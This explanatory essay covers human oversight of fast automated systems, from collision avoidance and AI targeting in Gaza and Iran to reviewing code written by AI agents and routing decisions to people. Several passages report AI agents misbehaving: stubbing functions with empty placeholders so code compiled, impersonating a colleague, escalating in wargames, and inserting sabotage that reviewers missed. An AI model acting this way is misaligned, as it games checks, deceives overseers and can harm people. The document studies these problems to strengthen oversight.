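On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

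Either plan could have worked if everyone had followed it. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the pilots, and TCAS could not take account of the controller's order. German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, but they also criticised unclear and inconsistent rules about which instruction took priority. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller gives the opposite instruction. Controllers still keep aircraft apart in the minutes before TCAS intervenes, when there is time for judgement.

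That rule is reasonable because TCAS has a narrow task, a deadline it can measure, and no need to judge anyone's intentions. The same is true of Auto GCAS. Such a rule also requires false interventions to be rare and fairly harmless. An unnecessary climb is usually a nuisance, but Patriot can kill a friendly crew if it launches when it shouldn't.

Patriot also had a deadline, but it had to identify approaching objects in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a target and a delay could allow a city to be destroyed. The same automation became far more dangerous in crowded skies. As Hawley accepts, it may still be necessary there when many missiles arrive at once, because a crew judging each one could be overwhelmed.

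## What does human approval amount to in war at machine speed?

A Patriot crew may have a minute to judge an approaching object. Officers who choose targets for air strikes often have longer, because most buildings will still be there the next day, but they have too many targets to judge. AI can search drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages much faster than analysts can, so it proposes many more targets a day. The number of people qualified to judge those targets, such as military lawyers and analysts who know the area, stays nearly fixed because training them takes years.

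If software lengthens the daily list from 50 targets to 1,000, 20 people working eight-hour shifts have less than ten minutes for each target. Giving every target a half-hour check would take 63 people.

### Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers described a far shorter check in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Lavender is an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants whom it could kill. The investigation relied on six officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war. It also quoted a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, argued that such technology would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets (extract on Progressive Hub).

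Lavender marked tens of thousands of people. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence, according to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024). One officer said people normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

The investigation also reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. The system might mark someone who shared a Hamas member's name or had inherited a member's phone number. Checking that the target is male would miss most of these errors, because a man misidentified by his name or phone number would still pass.

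According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. That reply is compatible with the officers' account, in which people made the decisions but examined little beforehand. The 20-second figure, however, is testimony from unnamed officers, and no outside body has published measured review times.

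### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States used AI targeting on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and drafts ways to carry out the attack.

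With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's rate is about one target every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to judge each target, because many of them worked in parallel and some targets were on lists that predated the war.

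One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US planners apparently believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Press accounts largely agree that their intelligence was out of date, but they disagree about AI's part in the mistake:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They believed the compound came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school.
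- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed the note because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
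- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor adds that several outlets, citing US officials, also blame over-reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Most of these accounts could be true at the same time. Software can recommend a site because people wrongly listed it as military years before, and people can then trust the recommendation too much.

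The official record is limited. In March, news reports said that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In April, Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, received the findings of a fuller investigation, according to a CNN report on Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. A United Nations mission reported that 157 people had died and that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not show what the person looked at before deciding.

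Minab is better evidence of approval based on bad data than of approval in a few seconds. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the old database entry without learning about the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the software gave people a reason to look again, and they chose not to take the time.

### The argument that control becomes nominal

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, had predicted this kind of failure in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), more than a year before the Iran war. The title refers to a television comedy in which two workers hide chocolates in their clothes because the conveyor belt moves too fast for them to wrap every one. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up.

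Hill and Gerras challenge the assumption that people and machines will outperform either alone because each has abilities the other lacks. They argue that putting people inside a very fast system can spoil what both do well, in three steps:

1. More sensors, large numbers of autonomous weapons and closer links between units create more decisions, which are also more complex and more urgent. People cannot slow the clock.
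2. A bottleneck forms. While one decision waits, the information behind the next ones goes out of date, so delays compound.
3. People under this strain can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, so they improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them.

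Each improvisation clears the queue and keeps a person formally in the loop, but the machine in effect makes the decisions. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

The evidence for the first step is good, at least on the volume of targets. One Lavender user they quote said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. Reviewing those would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,000 hours at 30 minutes each, which is about nine years of full-time work for one person.

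But commanders create part of the demand. Before the war in Gaza, Israel had reserved such killings for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed, according to Fortune (2024). Letting the army target junior members would have lengthened the list even without AI. Target lists also don't always keep growing. In July 2026, the head of Central Command reportedly told the White House that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted. A slower campaign would have taken longer to get through that list. The delay may have mattered for mobile missile launchers, but less for fixed buildings.

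The second step also depends on choices that people make in advance. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. For 1,000 targets at half an hour each, 32 people could do this in two eight-hour days. A large military can find that many reviewers if it considers the work important. Instead, Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the Pentagon ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. These specialists may not have reviewed every target, but losing them made careful review harder just as the number of targets rose.

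The strongest evidence for the third step concerns deference. Another Lavender user told the investigation that he did dozens of 20-second reviews a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sixty such reviews take only 20 minutes, so he had time to look longer unless other work filled his day. The army had also told officers that they didn't need to check the machine's reasons. The brief reviews therefore look more like a low standard approved by superiors than improvisation by overwhelmed people. Commanders can raise such a standard, so the outcome was not inevitable.

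Bundling is easier to assess with arithmetic. If each of 40 targets has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the bundle contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Someone who approves a whole bundle at once will therefore usually approve at least one wrong target. Bundling is less of a problem when the items share the feature the approver has to judge. For example, an officer may be able to judge 40 parts of one isolated radar station together, but not 40 houses in different streets.

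Hill and Gerras give no wartime example of people changing settings without permission. The closest evidence comes from programmers, about half of whom wrote rules that let Claude Code run some commands without approval. Those programmers were free to change their settings, but soldiers may be punished for doing so.

The three steps describe a real danger, but they don't establish that fully autonomous weapons are inevitable. That conclusion follows only if the military keeps the tempo, the target list and the number of reviewers as they are, and if delay does more harm than unexamined approvals. Hill and Gerras assert that it does in high-intensity war, but they don't measure either harm.

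### What US policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many decisions one person may handle. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an analysis published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation after the Iran war began, points out that an operator who merely scans a recommendation could satisfy the requirement. A weapon that acts without any approval could also satisfy it. The directive does include safeguards on testing, interfaces and operator control.

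It also covers weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets to people who then decide whether to strike. A target-selection process can therefore keep a person in charge of every strike without giving that person enough time to judge it.

In 2023, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, described the policy more simply when she said there is always a human responsible for the use of force. Investigators then know whom to hold to account after a mistake, but that person may still lack the time or information to prevent one.

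Policy in 2026 has mostly favoured speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called in January for an "AI-first" strategy, and in March the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it long-term status. In June, it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced the programme. They reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess whether operators could supervise such agents. Assessing this requires experiments with people, and it is hard to say how far an operator should rely on a system whose performance keeps changing.

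### Setting limits on speed

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences against incoming rockets and shells, which have to act within seconds or less. The group bases the five seconds largely on research into drivers taking over from automated cars, and concludes from it that awareness takes at least three seconds to form.

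Five seconds might help someone notice an obvious mistake, but the driving research gives little reason to think it is long enough for real judgement about a target. A driver needs to see where the nearby cars are, whereas an officer may need to find out who lives in a house. Lavender's 20-second reviews would have met the proposed five-second minimum. The group also says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If a minute was too short for a trained crew with poor information, five seconds would not have been enough either.

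The group calls its number a minimum and expects commanders to require more time when civilians are nearby. Even so, timing a review only shows how long a person could have looked. A better rule would cap a headquarters' daily approvals at the number its reviewers have time to check properly. A headquarters that reached the cap would have to hire reviewers or strike fewer targets, rather than quietly shorten the check. Requiring a comparison of old and recent images before any strike on a building could help even more. It might have exposed the error at Minab, which a longer look at the same file probably would not have done.

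Others would limit the tempo after something goes wrong. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could not have saved the children at Minab, but that strike came on the first day, and about 12,000 more targets followed within the month. An early audit could have found other outdated entries before forces acted on them. However, a pause also gives the enemy time to recover and gives commanders a reason not to classify harm as grave.

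A military could also limit fast approval to certain kinds of target. People might approve the interception of incoming shells as a class, but approve each attack on buildings or people individually. They would then spend their review time where mistakes kill civilians, provided that officers sort the targets correctly. That sorting could have failed at Minab, where planners' records listed the school as part of a military base. If the planners had exempted known bases from individual review, the exemption would have covered the school.

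All these limits slow some attacks. A commander can accept that when the target is a warehouse, since the main loss is a day's delay, but less easily when it is a launcher that will fire in ten minutes.

### Does speed protect people?

Supporters of faster targeting say speed saves lives. In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts much of that case while arguing for limits. Autonomous systems can take soldiers out of danger, and a side that sees and decides faster can strike before its enemy does. AI can also sort through more data than any staff could read, including data that would show that a target is civilian.

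Albergotti makes a similar argument about Minab, where an internet search could have revealed the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Speed is much easier to defend in this role, because a fast tool that looks for reasons not to strike gives reviewers more information, while one that proposes targets gives them more proposals to check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools designed to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

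Greater accuracy would not guarantee fewer deaths. If 1% of 100 strikes hit the wrong target, there is one mistake. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, there are 1.5 mistakes on average. Civilians would still benefit if the extra strikes ended the war sooner, but the war in Iran was still going on nine months after it began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

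*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software was introduced in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterward, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The military still keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes in the campaign, but it does undercut any confident claim that AI made those strikes safer.

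Shabibi also describes a US raid in Syria in 2019, when Maven quickly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, although the detection did not identify who was inside. The attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

### Escalation between fast systems

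Speed could also make wars harder to contain. Suppose two sides have systems that answer an attack within 30 seconds, and their leaders need ten minutes to confer. The systems could exchange 20 responses before either government decides whether to continue. A false alarm could start a real battle, in which every response after the first is a correct reaction to an actual attack.

People can interrupt that sequence by asking whether the first report was true or by choosing not to respond. But a government that builds in a pause may fear losing its weapons before the pause ends. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that even five seconds could be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems without a delay. Both sides might prefer a slower confrontation but still build faster systems because neither wants to be the only one that waits.

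Direct evidence is scarce. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) cites wargames in which AI models were more likely than people to escalate, sometimes to nuclear war. Those were 2024 models in invented crises, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would behave. But the concern about response times doesn't depend on AI being aggressive, because two cautious systems could react to each other's mistakes faster than their governments could talk.

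Lost communications make the choice harder. Autonomy is especially valuable when jamming cuts a weapon off from its controllers, because the weapon can continue its mission. But the controllers can't call it back, even if both governments have agreed to stop.

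## How do programmers check software that agents write faster than anyone can read?

Programmers usually have more time to check a machine's work than a Patriot crew does, because faulty code rarely does harm until someone runs it. But they struggle to keep up with the volume of code. Coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40, according to figures that Long and colleagues cite.

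### The Bun port

In May 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the old program at 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated it in 11 days while Sumner looked through their output for problems and changed their instructions. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

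The daily reading load would have been

535,000 lines / 11 days ≈ 48,600 lines a day

48,600 lines / 400 lines an hour ≈ 120 hours of reading a day

At an assumed pace of 400 lines an hour for careful review, 15 people would have had to read eight hours a day to keep up. Even at 40 lines a minute, the fastest reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, one person would have needed 20 hours a day. Both estimates are low because they use the size of the old program. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would have required about 230 hours of careful reading a day.

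### What stood in for reading

Sumner relied mainly on tests. A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. Bun's tests made more than a million such comparisons and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. They were a strong check because they existed before the port, so the agents had not written them to suit their own code. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running, which was a sensible precaution because the agents, when told earlier to make the code compile, had replaced some functions with empty placeholders.

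Tests miss whatever nobody thought to test. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards. In one, the number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A test on a small project would never reach that limit, but some users' projects did.

Sumner could also check the new code against the old program. The agents had translated it almost line by line, so he could read parts of the two versions side by side and look for missing steps or changed logic. But comparison can't reveal mistakes that were already in the original, and the port carried over at least one. It also works poorly where the same text means different things in the two languages, and such differences caused most of the regressions. For example, one line checked a result and also did necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the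 version that users receive. As a result, a feature that refreshes a web page during editing worked in the developers' version but failed in the released one.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, such as freeing memory that another component was still using. But because the reviewers and the writer were the same model, they may have missed the same errors. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. Sumner gives examples of what the reviewers caught but doesn't report what share of errors they caught.

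The port went well by ordinary standards. It had about one known regression for every 28,000 lines of the old program, and Sumner's team fixed them all. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting a copy. But the port was an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined the right behaviour almost everywhere. Someone adding a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and may have no tests until an agent writes them.

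### Plans, tests and skimming

Programmers use similar substitutes in everyday work, often with less to back them up. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers, and they recruited through professional contacts and referrals. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

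Much of the oversight took place before the agent started. Developers set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, many reviewed its output with the help of shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between."
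- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

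Some developers still read all the code when it had to fit into a larger system. This was slow, partly because they had not written it and partly because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, so they could have to reread the whole change after each round of corrections.

Programmers can catch a wrong goal in an agent's plan, which is short enough to read properly, but approving the plan gives them little assurance that the agent will follow it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. A plan listing those three steps would have looked fine, but the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended.

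Wang and colleagues also traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the mistake appeared before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A checker that read the record during each run could often have caught the mistake, but someone who read only the plan and the final answer would never have seen the evidence. The percentages depend on Claude's tracing of the errors, and they may not carry over to coding because most of the tasks involved answering questions.

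Tests have a different weakness when the agent writes them, because they can repeat its mistakes. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and the agent misreads this as more than 50 euros. It may write code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros and a test that expects the charge, so the test will pass. A person can catch the mistake by reading one line of the test, which is much quicker than reading the program, but only if they know the rule and look at that line.

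Skimming is understandable given how much there is to read. Long and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single request to Claude, which would take an average adult 13 minutes to read. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Sabotage is harder to spot than most accidental errors because it is meant to be hidden, but the developers who ignored a warning had been told where to look.

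Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, but the interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through, because nobody compared the developers' judgements with the code. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks in 2025, and reviewing a plan or taking a quick look probably covers less of what matters when an agent works for a whole day.

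### Several agents at once

A programmer who runs several agents has more code to review and less time to review it. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who estimated that 45% of their coding now involved several sessions at once. One usually had five or six running and was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Another said, "I'm not looking at code," and caught up on sessions by reading logs.

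Logs make it easier to switch between agents, but a reader can miss any mistake that the log leaves out. Long and colleagues surveyed the 16 participants in their later trial about their usual work before the trial began. Fifteen had trouble reconstructing why their agents had made particular decisions, and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. Most were fairly new to working this way, so some of these difficulties may ease with practice.

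### What happens to code review

In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. The best evidence on how AI affects this review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's pull request output within a year.

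The company roughly reached the target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The changes were also longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
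|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those two dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Written review therefore increased but covered a much smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. They may still have read the code in those pull requests, since good code may need no comment.

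Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as a bottleneck at the review stage.

Public software projects show the opposite pattern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects accept agents' changes sooner than people's, though the difference is negligible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds faster acceptance, and reports that agents' changes are less likely to get any review, although this gap is narrowing. A short wait can mean a change was simple or nobody checked it. The company study is better evidence about waiting because it compares similar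 changes by the same person.

AI reviewers have no such queue. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined 248,641 pull requests that were both written and reviewed by AI. The first review typically arrived after 1.2 minutes when the writer and reviewer were different AI products, and after 4.7 minutes when they were the same one. Different products might be less likely to miss the same errors, but only about 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests the study identified were reviewed by a different AI product.

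The extra code also creates review work for people who never chose to use an agent. Someone can now produce a contribution to a public project in minutes and leave a volunteer to judge whether it is any good. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

### Did the code get worse?

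He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the company's code.

This has several possible explanations. Automated review may have caught the problems that human reviewers used to catch, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. Or the harm may be slow to appear. If a change makes a program harder to understand, nobody will undo it within two weeks for that reason, but it may slow every later change. The study by He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how easy the code was to maintain.

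The result therefore counts against predictions of immediate disaster, at least in a company with generous AI budgets and many newer projects. It doesn't show that the company can do without the human review it lost. To test that, a company could randomly assign similar changes to human or automated review and count the faults over the following year.

### A research sprint that outran its reviewers

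Checking can fall behind in other work too. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, gave 12 researchers at Microsoft 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper with any of several AI tools. The researchers worked in three teams of four, each with a silent observer who recorded what the team did with the AI's output. The observers logged 33 interactions:

| Recorded outcome | Interactions |
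|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 |
| Modified | 5 |
| Rejected | 0 |
| No outcome recorded | 27 |

All three teams said they had trouble absorbing what the AI produced. Two admitted to pressing on at the expense of quality, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment. Some members of another team could not follow an AI-written summary full of unexplained acronyms. Each person worked in their own AI session, so teammates could not see how an answer had come about. One participant wrote, "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work."

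The 27 blanks in the log may mean that nobody evaluated the output, that people evaluated it privately, or that the observers could not keep up. Teams may therefore have accepted anywhere from one to 28 outputs unchanged.

The sprint also had only three teams. Even in a random sample, seeing a problem in all three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and this sample was not random, because the researchers all volunteered from the same organisation and worked in the same session. No team worked without AI, so the 100-minute deadline alone might have produced the same haste. Nobody scored the finished papers. Sankaran and Banerjee present the sprint as a source of hypotheses, and it can support little more than that. The larger company study is much stronger evidence that output can grow beyond what people can review.

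### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents damage the oversight they depend on. Agents produce more than people can follow, and they ask for approval from users who are also trying to do their own work. They say users get tired and take shortcuts, and over time get less practice at the work itself, which makes them worse at judging it.

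Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's older argument about fading skills. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward confident, skimmable output, which makes the next errors harder to notice. The paper proposes several kinds of support:

- Agents could make people think at important moments, for instance by asking for their own view before showing a recommendation.
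- Developers could limit what an agent may do alone, automate routine checks and let people review related actions together.
- Organisations could plant errors and watch for warning signs, such as review times that stay the same as the work gets more complex.
- Overseers could take breaks, share shifts and regularly do the work without AI.
- Employers could choose reviewers who know the subject, don't benefit from approval and won't lose out by working slowly.

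One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong explanation can mislead.

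The paper's evidence is stronger for overload than for lasting damage. The evidence for fading skills includes self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures whether programmers get worse at catching an agent's errors. The paper also relies on the developer interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, so the paper and the interviews are not fully independent. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and don't measure it. They also acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort and that employers could misuse data on how people review.

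Anthropic argues instead for relieving tired reviewers by replacing most permission prompts with an AI model that blocks actions that look harmful (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The company says the model caught more dangerous actions than developers did, which is believable given how few its human testers blocked. Agents also worked nine times longer between interruptions.

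People still step in at particular points. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four agents and looks in when necessary, but personally checks the code reviews the agents send to other teams. An engineer at the software company Gusto approves each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. A vendor chose to publish these success stories, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often it fails.

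An automated check that blocks an agent's dangerous actions can still miss bad code, such as a wrong tax calculation, because writing it doesn't look harmful. At Nuro, one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The check made it safer to leave the agent alone overnight, but someone still had to decide whether the code was right.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what agents can do, so the two sides differ mainly over what happens to people's attention once the prompts disappear. There is some reason for concern, because at the company He and colleagues studied, automated review took over much of the checking, yet the typical reviewer didn't comment on any more changes than before.

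Reviewing only the changes that an automated check flags can catch more faults than reviewing every change, if the check is good enough at picking out the risky ones. Suppose a reviewer has 50 hours for 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault. Spending three minutes on each change might catch a quarter of the faults, or five. Suppose instead that an automated check selects 100 changes that contain 14 of the faults. The reviewer can then spend half an hour on each and, if they catch 80% of the faults in those changes, will find about 11.

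These figures are invented, and with a less accurate check, skimming everything could easily be the better choice. If the check did no better than chance, the 100 changes it selected would contain about two faults, and the reviewer would find more by skimming everything. To match skimming, the tenth of the changes that the check selects must contain just under a third of all the faults. An organisation can plant known faults to find out whether its own check meets that threshold.

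## Which decisions should be sent to a person?

An organisation that can't review every case properly has to choose which ones to review. Computer scientists study this choice as "learning to defer", in which software estimates whether the machine should decide each case or pass it to a person. Sending people fewer cases eases the bottleneck and leaves them enough time to review each one rather than rubber-stamp it.

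### The price of a reviewer's time

The basic rule is to send a case to a person when the expected reduction in the cost of errors exceeds the price of the person's time:

c × (m − h) > price of a review

Here m is the chance that the machine gets the case wrong, h is the chance that the person does, and c is the cost of an error. Suppose a bank's software has flagged five payments as possible fraud, and its analyst has time to review two:

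| Payment | Machine wrong | Analyst wrong | Cost of an error | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | €1,000 | €50 |
| B | 10% | 2% | €5,000 | €400 |
| C | 30% | 10% | €1,000 | €200 |
| D | 20% | 5% | €1,000 | €150 |
| E | 5% | 10% | €10,000 | −€500 |

The analyst should review B and C, which lowers the expected loss on all five payments from €1,900 to €1,300. A third slot would be worth €150, because the analyst could use it to review D. The value of one more slot is the price of a review, and it depends on how many slots the analyst already has. The price is €200 with one slot and zero with four, when the machine still decides E because the analyst is more likely than the machine to get it wrong.

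The price also shows whether the bank has enough analysts. If an extra review costs €40 in wages, the bank should pay to have both D and A reviewed, because reviewing D saves €150 and reviewing A saves €50.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that a threshold of this kind is the best possible policy for any given model and any limit on the share of cases people can take. The limit determines the threshold. Some companies already adjust the threshold. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that staff can change when they are short-handed.

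When reviews differ in length, the saving per minute is usually a better guide. If B takes 40 minutes and D takes five, reviewing B saves €10 a minute and reviewing D saves €30, so an analyst who is short of time should generally start with D.

An older method, rejection learning, passes on the cases where the machine's predictions are least certain. It would send A and C to the analyst and save only €250 instead of €600. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer to correct this. It gives the example of software that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at this, the software should decide despite its uncertainty.

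The rule therefore needs estimates of both the person's and the machine's errors, which have to come from past cases. Researchers disagree about how to train the machine. Okati and colleagues show that when people and the machine share the work, a model trained to handle every case may do worse than one trained on the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a model specialised in this way will be weakest on the cases meant for people. The machine has to decide those cases if reviewers are off sick or overloaded. An organisation with unpredictable staffing has good reason to accept a slightly less specialised model.

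Some evidence suggests that routing works with real people. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used a first round of answers to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tested all five. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. In the best design, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining statements added almost nothing to accuracy.

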